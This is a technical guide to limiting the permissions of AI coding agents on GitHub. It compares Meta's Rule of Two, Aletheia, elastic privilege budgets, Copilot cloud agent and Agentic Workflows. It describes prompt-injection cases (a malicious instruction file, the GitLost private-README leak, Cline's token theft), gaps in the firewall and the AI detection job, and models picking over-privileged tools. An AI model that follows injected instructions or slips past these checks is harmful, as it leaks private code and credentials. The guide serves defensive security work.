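GitHub's permissions are still broader than the tasks agents are given. For example, an agent that has write access to issues so that it can label them can also close them and post comments. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a single file sets the agent's task, trigger, permissions and allowed outputs (*GH-AWTrace*, 2026), so a team can allow labels as the only output. Write access to "Contents" isn't limited to one branch, and it also covers the files that a project offers for download. GitHub limits Copilot, Claude and Codex to a single branch, but an organisation needs rulesets to protect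 its important branches from other agents.

Permission to run commands deserves the most thought. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) sorts a coding agent's effects into reading, writing and executing, and treats executing as the broadest. An unrestricted command can read secrets, use the network, install packages and rewrite the project's history, all with the user's privileges. An agent that implements features has to run tests, so it needs a sandbox. An agent that labels issues doesn't need to run commands, but the one on Cline's repository was able to.

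### Directories in a large repository

GitHub's permissions do not separate read access by directory, as Plumb points out. If a company keeps its invoices, documentation and payroll code as three directories in one repository, an agent given read access to fix invoices can also read payroll.

With code-owner rules, a company lists the people responsible for each directory, and a ruleset requires their approval before anyone merges a change there. The payroll team can then block a bad change to the payroll directory, but the rules don't stop an agent from reading it. Downloading only the invoices directory to the agent's machine doesn't prevent this either, because an agent that still holds a token for the repository can fetch the rest.

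If an agent has to hold a credential for the repository, the only way to hide some of the code from the agent, or from people who can steer it, is to split the repository. Payroll and public documentation, for example, clearly belong in separate repositories. Two services that the same team maintains, with similar code and no sensitive data, are probably better left together.

After the company moves the payroll directory to a new repository, the old repository's history still contains the files. The company has to remove them from that history or give the agent a repository that never held them. It should also replace any passwords the old history contains. This is a lot of work for an established monorepo, so separating the directory is much easier when a project starts.

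### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple test for dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading private code and commenting in public. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
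- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. A person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta" but covers more, because C includes making changes as well as sending data out. Willison, who coined the earlier term, welcomed the addition.

An agent that triages a public project's issues reads untrusted input (A), because strangers write the issues, and makes changes (C), because it adds labels. Under the rule, it therefore can't also have access to private data (B), so its token must cover only that public repository and it must hold no secrets. The workflow in the GitLost demonstration had all three. The rule is easy to apply here, and the restriction rarely gets in the way, since labelling rarely depends on private code.

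A feature-writing agent is harder to fit within Meta's rule. If it works in a private repository and pushes a branch, it has properties B and C, so it would have to avoid untrustworthy input (A) to run without supervision. In Meta's example, an internal coding agent does this by filtering everything it reads according to who wrote it. But feature work often involves a customer's bug report, a library's documentation or code from another project. *Authority Is Not a String* also counts the repository's own README, instruction files and code comments as untrusted. By that standard, almost every feature-writing agent has all three properties and needs supervision. Pull request reviewers check the code but not each network connection the agent makes while writing it, so the agent also needs a short list of permitted destinations.

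Meta allows an agent to change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could research a library on the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens private code. An agent writing a feature would still have to deliver its work at the end, so someone would need to check the change before it left the sandbox.

The rule is too coarse in several ways. Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that combining A and C can cause harm even without B, since a stranger may be able to make the agent change something it shouldn't. He reports that Meta changed the label for such pairs in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

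It can also be hard to tell whether an agent has B. A team checking Cline's issue-sorting agent against the rule would probably have found A and C but could easily have missed the shared cache that led to Cline's publishing credentials.

The properties are also all-or-nothing. Access to one private README and access to 300 private repositories both count as B, and adding a label counts as C just as publishing a release does. An administrator can use the rule to reject a dangerous design, but not to decide whether an agent should have access to 12 repositories or 40. The rule doesn't address an agent's own mistakes, and Meta describes it as a supplement to least privilege, not a substitute.

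### Aletheia: removing one permission at a time

GitHub offers a rough way to find the permissions an app needs. When its API refuses a request for lack of permission, a header in the response lists the permissions it needed. A developer can therefore start with too little access and add to it. But this only shows what the agent tried to do, which may include things the task didn't require.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a task requires a permission by taking that permission away. It applies the method to repository instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, which tell agents how a project works. Someone who can edit such a file may be able to add a request for access unrelated to the task.

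In their running example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive to another computer first. The test has four steps:

1. A language model translates the file's requests into separate permissions. Here there are three: to read the archive, run the transfer tool and connect to the other computer.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all the permissions.
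3. It does the task again from the same starting point with one permission missing, and repeats this for each permission. The upload instruction stays in the file throughout.
4. Ordinary software tests check whether the function works after each run.

A permission is unnecessary if the agent passes the tests both with every permission its file requests and with that one removed, provided that removing it reduces the agent's access. If the file also requests permission to read the whole folder, for example, removing permission to read the archive inside it changes nothing, so a passing test doesn't show whether the agent needs it. A file that requests n permissions takes n + 1 runs, one with all of them and one with each removed in turn.

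Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious files in the evaluation and three of the 85 harmless ones (3.5%). Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average, so teams can afford to test a file whenever someone edits it.

The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it seems, because Shi and colleagues used the same task, renaming a function, and the same model, GPT-5.5, for every file. Renaming requires very little access, so almost any additional request will look unnecessary. A task that needs the network, such as updating a library, would be a harder test and might produce more false alarms.

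Aletheia also doesn't find the smallest possible set of permissions. If either of two editing tools can do the job, it will classify each one as unnecessary, even though removing both would make the task impossible. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was needed, because the agent may have failed for another reason.

Aletheia controls files, programs and network connections in a sandbox. Shi and colleagues did not apply it to GitHub's permissions, but an organisation could borrow the idea by replaying a few completed tasks in a copy of the repository, with a different permission missing from the agent's token each time.

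### Elastic least privilege

Fixed permissions have to cover the most demanding task an agent will receive. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an assistant asked to summarise one repository's open issues. The assistant needs two read-only tools, but a typical classic personal access token gives it about 40, including 16 that can change things, in every repository the user can open. A narrower token would suit the summary but might not allow the next task, such as fixing a broken build.

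They propose that an agent hold a small baseline of access and borrow more when it needs to, within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires automatically. A "ceiling" forbids some combinations outright, including the three properties in the Rule of Two. Borrowed access has a price per minute:

price = s × (the sum of h × w over all borrowed permissions)

Here w is the power of a permission, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of a forbidden combination that the session has already reached. If the session has one of the Rule of Two's properties, s is 1.5, and if it has two, s is 3. The system always refuses the third property. The agent draws on a budget that refills slowly, and it loses every permission it has borrowed if the budget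 runs out.

In one example, an agent has a budget of 600 units and works for someone with access to 50 repositories. It has read public issues, so it already has one property, and reading a public repository's code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing there adds a second property, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute, or 14 with the surcharge for a repeated request. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, then reads and writes for six more and returns its access. This uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 20 × 12 = 240.

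The same example includes a prompt injection that makes the agent request temporary access to private repositories, one a minute. It gets access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for another. The ceiling blocks its attempts to publish what it has read, even after that access expires, because a session keeps its properties until it ends. This is stricter than Meta's rule and would not allow Meta's example of an agent that uses the web first and opens private code afterwards.

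All these figures come from a short simulation with parameters that Parkinson and colleagues chose for illustration. The protection works only if every credential passes through the system, so an agent could bypass it with an SSH key left on its machine. Even when the budget works as intended, an agent can read a lot of private code in ten minutes, so the ceiling matters much more than the prices. GitHub's installation tokens last an hour, so for shorter loans the system would have to revoke tokens early or stand between the agent and GitHub.

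The prices are also meant to encourage agents to choose less powerful tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version on eight models and 544 scenarios. Each scenario had three ordinary tools and three that were more powerful, and any of the six could complete the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error.

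When the models were shown how much privilege each tool carried, they were less likely to use a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. The largest drop, for Qwen3.5-397B, was from 38.4% of scenarios to 19.1%. But most of that improvement was only a delay, because the model tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. When the researchers also told it to prefer the least privilege, it completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%, but still used one in 39.3% of scenarios. Newer models may do better, but an organisation shouldn't give an agent a powerful credential and rely on it to use that credential sparingly.

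### Do agents work better when they see more code?

Developers reasonably object to narrow access because an agent that can't see the library its code depends on has to guess how the library behaves, and may guess wrong.

*WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 89 tasks that required changes in two or three repositories. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6-sol attempted each task both in a single run with all the repositories together and in separate runs, one for each repository that needed changes. A task counted as solved only if all of those repositories passed their tests.

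| | All repositories together | One repository at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes solved | 10 of 29 | 13 of 29 |
| Features solved | 26 of 60 | 19 of 60 |
| All tasks solved | 36 of 89 | 32 of 89 |
| Average requests to the model per task | 95 | 297 |

Overall, 12 tasks succeeded only with the wide view and eight only with the narrow one, a difference that could easily be chance. The split between features and bug fixes is plausible, though the samples are small. Features often need new behaviour to match across two repositories. In one task, the agent with the narrow view made incorrect assumptions about the other repository and wrote incompatible code. On a bug fix, the agent with the wide view repaired one repository and missed the other. Another drawback of working separately is that it took three times as many requests.

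The experiment restricted reading and writing together, so it can't show which restriction mattered. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. Each of its 171 tasks requires changes to at least two repositories, and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5% of them. The researchers then split the two-repository tasks into halves, where the agent could see both repositories but needed to change only one. The model solved 64.6% of the halves. Half a task is easier than a whole one, so this doesn't prove that limiting changes to one repository helps, but it does suggest that an agent can do useful work when it sees both repositories and changes only one.

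Giving an agent more of a repository's code does not always help. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 either whole files or only the parts it had to edit, with some surrounding code. The model solved 19 of 70 problems with the whole files and 25 with the trimmed versions, which were about a quarter as long, but the difference was not statistically significant. Summaries were a poor substitute for code. In a separate test, the model answered 27 of 45 questions about how code behaved from the source, but only four from a summary.

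Sam-Bodden told the model where to make its edits and did not let it run the code. A real agent has to find the right place first, and seeing more of the repository may help. *ContextBench* (2026) reports that agents that explore broadly find more of the relevant code but also collect more irrelevant code.

These measurements support letting an agent read a few related repositories, especially for feature work, but not all 300. In WideSWE, the agent could see at most 20 repositories beyond those it had to change, and the median was three.

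### When wide reading is acceptable

Read-only access can still expose sensitive information. OpenAI's guide warns that approving an agent's outgoing messages does not undo a read of sensitive data, and that an organisation cannot always reverse a disclosure. However, wider read access sometimes helps the agent do its job, and the risk is small in some companies.

A company might already let all its engineers read its 200 internal repositories, which contain no customer records or passwords. If only employees can start an agent and it replies only in those repositories, it reveals little to anyone who couldn't already read them. Letting it read all of them is reasonable if no text from outsiders reaches it, its network access is limited, and the company trusts everyone who holds the agent's credential. If the same agent starts to answer public issues, it should lose access to the internal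 repositories.

Write access to many repositories is much harder to justify because tasks rarely need it. Wang and colleagues examined 1.7 million pull requests from 103 groups of related projects, and only about 6% explicitly linked to another repository in the same group. Even in CrossSWE, which includes only tasks that span repositories, 165 of the 171 tasks involve two repositories and none involves more than five. An agent can start with write access to one repository and be granted access to a specific second one when the task requires it. Even a change to all 300 of a company's repositories, such as a new copyright notice, can be split into 300 short sessions, each with write access to only one repository.

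## Can an agent do useful work without holding secrets or write access?

Anyone who can steer an agent can use its credentials, however narrow they are. Two GitHub designs keep more of those credentials away from the agent. Copilot cloud agent works on a temporary machine and can push to only one branch, and GitHub applies the same protections to Claude and Codex. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can't write to the repository by default. It proposes changes, and separate jobs check and apply them with their own limited tokens.

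An agent can sort issues, draft replies and propose fixes under either design. But both designs let the agent publish text, which may include any private information it has read. Many of the protections also depend on settings that the people in charge of a single repository can change.

### One branch on a temporary machine

According to GitHub, only people with write access can start the cloud agent by hand, and by default automations ignore events triggered by anyone else. Whoever sets up an automation chooses its tools, so an automation that sorts issues doesn't have to be given a tool for changing code.

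When someone mentions the agent in an existing pull request, it can push to that pull request's branch. Otherwise, GitHub creates a new branch and lets the agent push only there. The agent can't run Git's push command itself and can make only simple pushes, so an instruction to overwrite the main branch would fail even if the model followed it. The agent opens its pull requests as drafts, and a person has to mark them as ready for review.

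GitHub's filter for hidden text limits what outsiders can slip into an issue, although instructions in plain view still reach the agent.

### What the firewall covers

According to GitHub's firewall guide, the firewall's recommended list of permitted hosts covers package registries for popular programming languages, operating-system packages, container registries, certificate authorities and the hosts that supply browsers for testing. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A maintainer can then judge whether the agent was looking for a missing library or doing something suspicious.

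Administrators can add to the list either a domain, which also covers its subdomains, or a specific web address, which covers only that path and anything below it. If a company keeps many projects' packages on one internal server, adding only the address of the project the agent needs is safer than adding the whole domain.

GitHub warns customers not to treat the firewall as a comprehensive security solution. It applies only to programs that the agent starts from its command line, not to MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the machine, and a sophisticated attack may get around it. The firewall controls where the agent can connect but not what it sends. Package registries accept uploads as well as downloads, so code might still leave through a permitted address.

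### A separate store for the agent's secrets

The cloud agent has no access to a repository's ordinary workflow secrets, such as the password for publishing a release. Administrators put anything the agent needs in a separate "Agents" store. They once had to do this one repository at a time, but an organisation can now share a secret with any or all of its repositories, according to GitHub's *More flexible secrets and variables for Copilot cloud agent*.

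In the invoice example, the password to the live billing system would stay with the workflow secrets. A token for downloading the company's private packages, preferably read-only, could go in the Agents store. Separating the two stores protects the billing password but not the package token, which the agent can read and could leak. Sharing that token with all 300 repositories would save time but make it available to a session in any of them.

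The machine an agent runs on can keep data after a session stops. Agent sessions can run on GitHub Actions or in a cloud sandbox, a lighter environment that lets people resume their work, according to GitHub's guide for enterprises. When sandboxes were in preview, GitHub explained that stopping a sandbox session saves its files and environment variables until someone deletes the session. If the agent wrote a token to a file, the saved copy could contain it.

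### Why workflows wait for a person

Restricting the agent to one branch would achieve little if code on that branch could immediately run with the organisation's secrets. A workflow may run any test the agent has just written, and it may have a publishing password or a token that can write to the repository. By default, GitHub therefore doesn't run workflows on the agent's pull request until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows".

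GitHub advises the reviewer to be especially alert to changes in workflow files. Changes to the tests deserve attention too, because an unchanged workflow will run whatever code they contain.

Since March, repository administrators have been able to skip this approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that requiring approval makes people wait longer to find out whether the tests pass. The agent can run tests on its own machine in the meantime, so the delay matters most for projects whose tests need secrets or special equipment.

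### One issue in Agentic Workflows

GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on 28 October, as Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. GitHub designed the system assuming that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't. The compiler that turns a team's plain-language file into a workflow rejects unsafe settings and fixes each outside component to an exact version, so a later change to that component can't enter the workflow unnoticed.

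Suppose a stranger reports the Australian invoice bug in a public repository. The repository has a workflow that accepts issues from anyone and may add labels and post one comment. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the stages it would go through:

1. The workflow checks whether the person who triggered it has the role its author requires. Here, the author has let anyone trigger it.
2. The workflow cleans the issue's text. It replaces links to untrusted sites with "(redacted)", turns HTML tags into harmless text and cuts off very long input.
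3. The agent starts in a container, a closed-off environment on the machine, with a firewall and read-only access to GitHub.
4. To read the invoice code, the agent sends a request to GitHub's MCP server. This runs in another container, which holds the GitHub token.
5. To consult the language model, the agent sends a request to a proxy, a relay program in a third container. The proxy adds the model key and forwards the request.
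6. The agent proposes a "bug" label and a comment. The system saves both in a file, and the agent's job ends.
7. Automatic filters check the proposals and remove anything that looks like a secret. A detection job, which can't write to the repository, then looks for signs of an attack.
8. If the proposals pass, separate jobs add the label and post the comment. Their tokens can write to issues but not to code.

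The agent's job never had a token with write access, so GitHub can reasonably say that even a fully compromised agent cannot change the repository directly. If the workflow could also open pull requests, the job that opened them would need write access to code, but the agent still wouldn't.

| Credential | Where it is | How the agent can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Model key | The proxy's container | It can send requests to the model but can't read the key |
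| GitHub token for reading | The MCP server's container | It can read through the tools that the workflow allows |
| GitHub token for writing | A later job, after the agent has finished | It can only propose changes |

The proxy protects the key from theft. However, GitHub cautions that the proxy doesn't check which program in the agent's container is sending a request, so a malicious library there could also use the model at the organisation's expense. By default, GitHub caps each run at 1,000 AI credits ($10) and each workflow at 5,000 credits ($50) a day, which should keep the bill small.

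### The end of the personal-token requirement

Until June 2026, GitHub's agentic workflows needed a personal access token to use Copilot. They can now use the GITHUB_TOKEN instead, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026). When a workflow runs in an organisation's repository, the organisation now pays for the model directly. GitHub can't attribute this cost to a person, so individual spending limits don't apply, and administrators have to set limits for the organisation or for each workflow.

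The change removed a long-lived credential from many repositories. But a workflow still needs an additional token or app to read another private repository, and that kind of access made the GitLost leak possible.

### What a check on writes can miss

The filters control the type and number of changes an agent can make. An author can allow comments but not pull requests, for instance, or allow at most three pull requests per run, so an agent under someone else's control can't flood a project with hundreds. The filters can also strip web addresses from what the agent writes.

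The detection job uses a language model to look for prompt injection, leaked credentials and malicious code. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, a single finding blocks every proposed change, and so does a failure of the job itself. By default, the job uses the same AI engine as the agent, so text that works against the agent may well work against the detection job too. Workflow authors can make the check more independent by choosing a different engine or adding conventional security scanners.

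Private text is harder to catch because a comment that summarises a private repository may look like a helpful answer and contain no password or malicious code. The detection job has access to the workflow's instructions and the proposed changes but not the live repository, so it may be unable to detect that a paragraph came from a private file. The GitLost demonstration, where a permitted public comment contained a private README, shows that this is a practical problem.

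Restricting what the agent can write is more reliable. An agent that can only choose from a fixed list of eight labels has 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations per issue, which can carry eight bits of information, or about one character of text. An attacker would need thousands of issues to extract one README through labels, whereas a single comment could hold all of it.

A team that wants the agent to write comments can instead let it read only public repositories. Rojas also mentions new isolated areas, called enclaves, that are supposed to prevent leaks when a workflow spans several repositories. They may help, but GitHub doesn't appear to have published any tests of them against an attack like GitLost.

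### If an outsider controls the agent

Suppose an outsider has gained full control of the agent through prompt injection, and the organisation has kept the default settings. The two designs would then allow different things:

| Could the outsider... | Cloud agent | Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| Change the main branch directly? | No | No |
| Change code on another branch? | Yes, on one branch | Only by proposing a change that passes the checks, if the workflow allows pull requests |
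| Read the secrets stored for workflows? | Only if a person lets a workflow run the agent's code | No |
| Read credentials supplied for the agent's work? | Yes, anything in the Agents store for that repository | No, they are in other containers |
| Publish private text the agent has read? | Yes, if its pull request is public | Yes, in a permitted comment or pull request |

Agentic Workflows protects credentials better than the cloud agent does and checks changes before they reach the repository. The cloud agent has the advantage that only people with write access can give it tasks. A workflow that sorts issues from strangers can't have that restriction, so it needs the additional protection more.

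Neither design does much to prevent leaks when the agent can read private material and write in public. For example, if an administrator connected a public repository to an internal database through an MCP server, the cloud agent could copy customer records into a pull request, and the firewall would not stop it.

### Direct write access and custom jobs

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections of Agentic Workflows don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. If a workflow's author gives the agent's job write access to code, the agent can make changes without going through the filters or the detection job. The compiler's strict mode, which is on by default, rejects such permissions.

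Custom jobs are easier to overlook. A team might add its own job that takes the agent's answer and updates a customer database. GitHub's filters don't cover that database, so the team has to write its own checks and protect the database password itself.

Custom steps that run before the agent starts can also expose credentials to it. Many coding agents break in a fully closed container because they expect to find compilers and other tools on the machine, so GitHub has a more permissive mode that gives the agent access to parts of the host machine, including its home directory. If a custom step has left a credential there, the agent may be able to read it. GitHub's claim that the agent has "0 secrets" describes the default setup, and GitHub tells customers to review custom steps and integrations separately.

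Some teams skip Agentic Workflows and run an agent as a step in an ordinary workflow. GitHub warns that running Copilot's command-line tool this way gives it broad access to the workflow's environment, and that workflows triggered by pull requests from forks (other people's copies of a repository) are particularly at risk. The agent that led to the theft of a publishing token from Cline's repository also ran in an ordinary workflow. A short-lived GITHUB_TOKEN is still worth using here, but it doesn't separate the agent from the other programs and files in the job.

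### Settings that weaken the protections

| Setting | Default | Who can change it | What the organisation gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud agent's firewall | On | Repository administrators, unless the organisation has fixed it | Limits on where the agent's commands can send data |
| Additions to the firewall's list | Allowed | Repository administrators, unless the organisation forbids it | A short list of destinations |
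| Approval before workflows run | On | Repository administrators | A human check before the agent's code can reach workflow secrets |
| Machine for the cloud agent | GitHub's own, with Linux | Developers who edit the setup file, unless the organisation has fixed it | The built-in firewall, if they choose a self-hosted or Windows machine |
| Security checks on the cloud agent's code | On | Repository administrators | Automatic scanning before the agent finishes |
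| Threat detection in Agentic Workflows | On | The workflow's author | The AI check before changes take effect |
| Agentic Workflows on pull requests from forks | Off | The workflow's author | Protection from code that outsiders submit |

Organisation owners have been able to control the firewall centrally since April. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* says that each central setting lets individual repositories decide by default, so an owner who has never opened the settings page may have some repositories with no firewall. Owners can use one setting to fix the firewall to "Enabled" and another to block custom additions, and can still add an internal package server for all repositories.

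Requiring approval for workflow runs seems harder to control centrally. GitHub's enterprise guide says that repository administrators will be able to turn off this requirement, and advises companies to discuss it with them in advance. A company that wants this protection everywhere may have to check each repository.

An administrator who turns off a protection to make Copilot faster has probably turned it off for Claude and Codex too.

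### Self-hosted machines

Self-hosted runners are machines that customers provide for GitHub Actions. Companies use them to give the cloud agent access to internal systems or to match their existing test setup. But the agent's built-in firewall doesn't work on these machines, and GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* tells customers to turn it off because the agent can't start there otherwise. The firewall doesn't work with Windows either.

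The company itself then has to restrict the agent's network access. Otherwise, a manipulated agent could reach the internal systems that led the company to use its own machine. GitHub recommends deleting each machine after one job so that nothing from one session is available to the next.

Codex needs somewhat wider network access than the other agents. GitHub's instructions require a company that runs Codex on a self-hosted machine to allow five additional addresses belonging to npm, a public package registry. They list no additional addresses for Claude. A company that already downloads packages from npm has probably already allowed some of these, but one that blocks public registries will have to decide whether Codex is worth the exception.

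The agent's setup file is also an unreliable way to start a company's own security software. If a setup step fails, the agent skips the remaining steps and starts work anyway, so a network monitor due to start in one of those steps would be missing for the whole session. Building such controls into the machine or the network is safer because a failed setup step can't remove them.

### What the protections cost

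GitHub describes withholding secrets from agents as a trade-off between security and utility, since coding requires broad access to tools and files. Its threat detection documentation also includes advice on false alarms and on large changes that cause the check to time out. GitHub suggests splitting such changes into smaller pull requests, which may be good practice anyway but creates more work for reviewers.

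Another drawback of applying changes only after the agent has finished is that the agent can't open a pull request, see an official check fail and fix the problem in the same run. It can run tests inside its container, but fixing a failed official check takes another run. This makes no difference for a label or a single comment, but a difficult feature may need several rounds of fixes. The cloud agent suits that work better because it can respond to comments and push again to the same branch.

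GitHub does not appear to have published measurements of how often the firewall blocks a download the agent needs, or how often threat detection rejects harmless work. In GitHub's June product announcement, James Hoare of the retailer Marks & Spencer said work that once took hours of engineering effort now takes minutes. That suggests agents can be useful under these restrictions, but it is a customer endorsement and includes no failure rate.

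GitHub's project page shows six sample runs of a workflow that sorts issues. Five finished after 9 to 15 turns, or rounds of work by the model, and the sixth stopped at its spending cap after 44. Together they cost $2.57. The runs are an illustration of the cost report, so a company can't use them to estimate how many of its own runs would fail.

A company can collect better evidence from its own repositories. Agentic Workflows has a "staged" mode that shows the changes an agent would make without applying them. A team could run its issue-sorting workflow in this mode for a few weeks, then count how many useful changes the checks rejected and how many bad ones they allowed. For the cloud agent, the firewall's warnings in pull requests show which requests it blocked. If most of those requests were to one internal package server, an administrator can allow that address and leave the firewall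 on.

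## What should be checked before an agent is enabled?

Many of an agent's limits depend on settings that somebody has to check, ideally before the agent has access, when checking is easiest. The order of the checks matters because a company needs to know what its existing agents can reach before it can tell what a new one would add. It also needs to know what access a vendor would get before it can ask the vendor useful questions.

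| Step | Evidence that settles it | Result that should stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List existing agents and credentials | Every app, agent and token has a named person who can explain it | Nobody can explain a credential that can change code |
| 2. Work out the new agent's effective permissions | A list of what one session can read, change and contact, compared with the planned tasks | The agent could publish private material or change deployment code, and no setting prevents it |
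| 3. Prepare the repositories | A test pull request that the rules block or allow as intended | The company can't apply its rules to a sensitive repository |
| 4. Question the vendor | Written answers, preferably in the contract | The vendor won't say who holds the keys or promise to report a breach |
| 5. Run a trial | Records of deliberate attempts to exceed the agent's limits | One of the attempts succeeds |
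| 6. Set a renewal date | A date and a person responsible for the decision | Nobody will take responsibility |

If a step gives a bad result, the company can often fix the fault or leave some repositories out, then repeat the step.

### Listing existing agents and credentials

An organisation's owner can see its installed GitHub Apps, their permissions and the repositories they can access on a settings page or through the API. For companies with many organisations, GitHub (2025) introduced a permission that lets an auditing app read this information across the enterprise. The write version of this permission is much more dangerous because an app that holds it can install other apps with access to every repository.

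The settings page does not include partner agents such as Claude and Codex. An owner has to check their switches separately and search the audit log for actions by "anthropic code agent" and "openai code agent", the names GitHub gives their apps.

Personal access tokens are harder to find. Owners can list and revoke fine-grained tokens but not classic ones, according to GitHub's *Reviewing and revoking personal access tokens in your organization*. A classic token that a developer gave an agent last year may still work without appearing in any list the owner can see. The owner can solve this by blocking classic tokens from the organisation. This will probably break some forgotten scripts, so the company should announce the change first.

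OAuth apps need an owner's approval by default. However, GitHub's *About OAuth app access restrictions* warns that members can still authorise "privileged" OAuth apps and use them to access the organisation's data.

Vendors also issue credentials. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, a team that runs Claude in GitHub's workflows stores a key as a secret, usually named ANTHROPIC_API_KEY or CLAUDE_CODE_OAUTH_TOKEN. Searching for those names is a quick way to find teams that already use Claude. Agents on laptops may leave no trace in GitHub's settings, so someone has to ask developers whether they use them.

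### Who can add an app

The list soon goes out of date if many people can add apps. By default, GitHub gives them these rights:

| Person | What they can install |
|---|---|
| Organisation owner | Any app, on some or all of the organisation's repositories |
| Repository administrator, including an outside collaborator | An app on the repositories they administer, unless it requests organisation-level permissions, repository administration or repository creation |
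| Other members and outside collaborators | Nothing, but they can ask an owner |
| Enterprise owner | On the enterprise account, only apps that belong to the enterprise or one of its organisations |

The last rule means a company can't install an outside vendor's app on its whole enterprise account, so someone has to install it in each organisation.

According to GitHub, the December 2025 setting that stops repository administrators from installing apps also stops them from adding their repositories to an app the organisation already has. The October 2026 changes do not appear to have weakened this setting, and when GitHub announced them, it recommended the setting to owners who want to keep control of installations.

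Since the October changes, organisations that haven't restricted repository administrators from adding repositories to an app have more reason to do so. Claude's GitHub App, for example, can read an organisation's member list, which is an organisation-level permission, so an owner has to install the app first. If the owner chooses ten repositories, the administrator of an eleventh can now add that repository without asking the owner. A company that relies on a chosen list of repositories should therefore turn on the restriction before it installs the app.

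Owners can also decide who may request apps. GitHub's *Controlling who can request apps for your organization is now generally available* (2026) describes three options: members and outside collaborators, members only, or nobody. If an owner blocks both installations and requests, repository administrators have no official way to get an app. Some may give an agent a personal access token instead, which is worse for the company, so members should usually be able to request apps.

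### When an app asks for more permissions

An app's permissions can grow after the review. When an installed app requests more, GitHub notifies the organisation's owner, and the app keeps its old permissions until the owner accepts. If the owner refuses, the app stays installed, but some of its features may not work.

Anthropic warns that its app may request permissions before the features that need them exist. Its example is a change from read to write access for GitHub Actions, which would let the app re-run workflows as well as view them. An owner who can't connect a request to a feature the company uses should refuse it and ask the vendor to explain it.

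GitHub doesn't notify the owner when an app requests only additional permissions over people's own accounts, such as reading their email addresses. The app prompts each person to authorise it again, so developers need to know whom to consult before they agree.

### Working out what the new agent could do

The reviewer should first check the app's actual permissions, because a product description may cover only some of them. Claude's GitHub App has 13 permissions, but the tool that runs Claude in GitHub's workflows relies on only three: write access to code, issues and pull requests. The others support other Claude features and include write access to workflow files and to repository hooks, which notify outside addresses of events. GitHub doesn't let an owner accept only some of the app's permissions.

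A company that wants only the workflow tool can create its own app with the three permissions. That app can't edit workflows, but the company has to protect the app's private key. Anthropic's automatic code review would still need the official app.

Owners can't tell from a connection's name what access it gives. According to OpenAI's *Connecting GitHub to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's GitHub app can only read repositories, and people who want to push code should use Codex. But Codex appears to use the same connection, judging by *Admin Setup*, OpenAI's guide for administrators. An owner who approved the connection for reading code should check its permissions again before anyone turns on Codex.

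The reviewer must also check who can start the agent. Claude's workflow tool normally blocks people without write access, but a workflow's author can exempt particular users, and scheduled runs skip the check. Searching the workflow files for "allowed_non_write_users" will find the exemptions.

Outside tools need a separate check. An enterprise can keep a registry of MCP servers that its developers may use, but GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* says that private registries don't apply to cloud agents. The reviewer therefore has to check the MCP servers configured in each repository and in any custom agents the enterprise has defined.

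These checks produce a short description of what the agent can do in one session. It should be specific enough to compare with the agent's tasks, such as "can read and change the invoices repository, can download packages from two registries" rather than "has access to GitHub". If the description includes access that none of the tasks needs, the company should remove that access or run the agent another way.

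### GitHub's advice on preparing repositories

GitHub's guide for enterprises preparing to enable Copilot's cloud agent recommends using a custom property to label the repositories where agents will work, then applying a ruleset to those repositories. The ruleset might require a code scan before anyone can merge a change. Most of the guide also applies to Claude and Codex.

Existing rules may also block the agent. Copilot can sign its commits but may be unable to follow other rules about commit metadata, such as a required message format. One test pull request in each group of similar repositories should reveal such conflicts. If a rule blocks harmless work, the company should decide whether the rule is still useful rather than quietly exempt the agent.

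GitHub also advises companies to list the agent's configuration files in a CODEOWNERS file and require the named team's approval for changes. These files deserve more protection than ordinary code because a bad instruction merged into one can affect every later session. GitHub's guide refers to Copilot's files, so a company that adds Claude should also list CLAUDE.md, where Claude looks for a project's rules. The CODEOWNERS file should list itself too, or someone could remove the protection without the team's approval.

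The guide also recommends using the separate Agents store for secrets, choosing short-lived machines if the company supplies its own, and telling repository administrators in advance whether they may turn off workflow approval. An organisation's owner can require every repository to use the approved type of machine.

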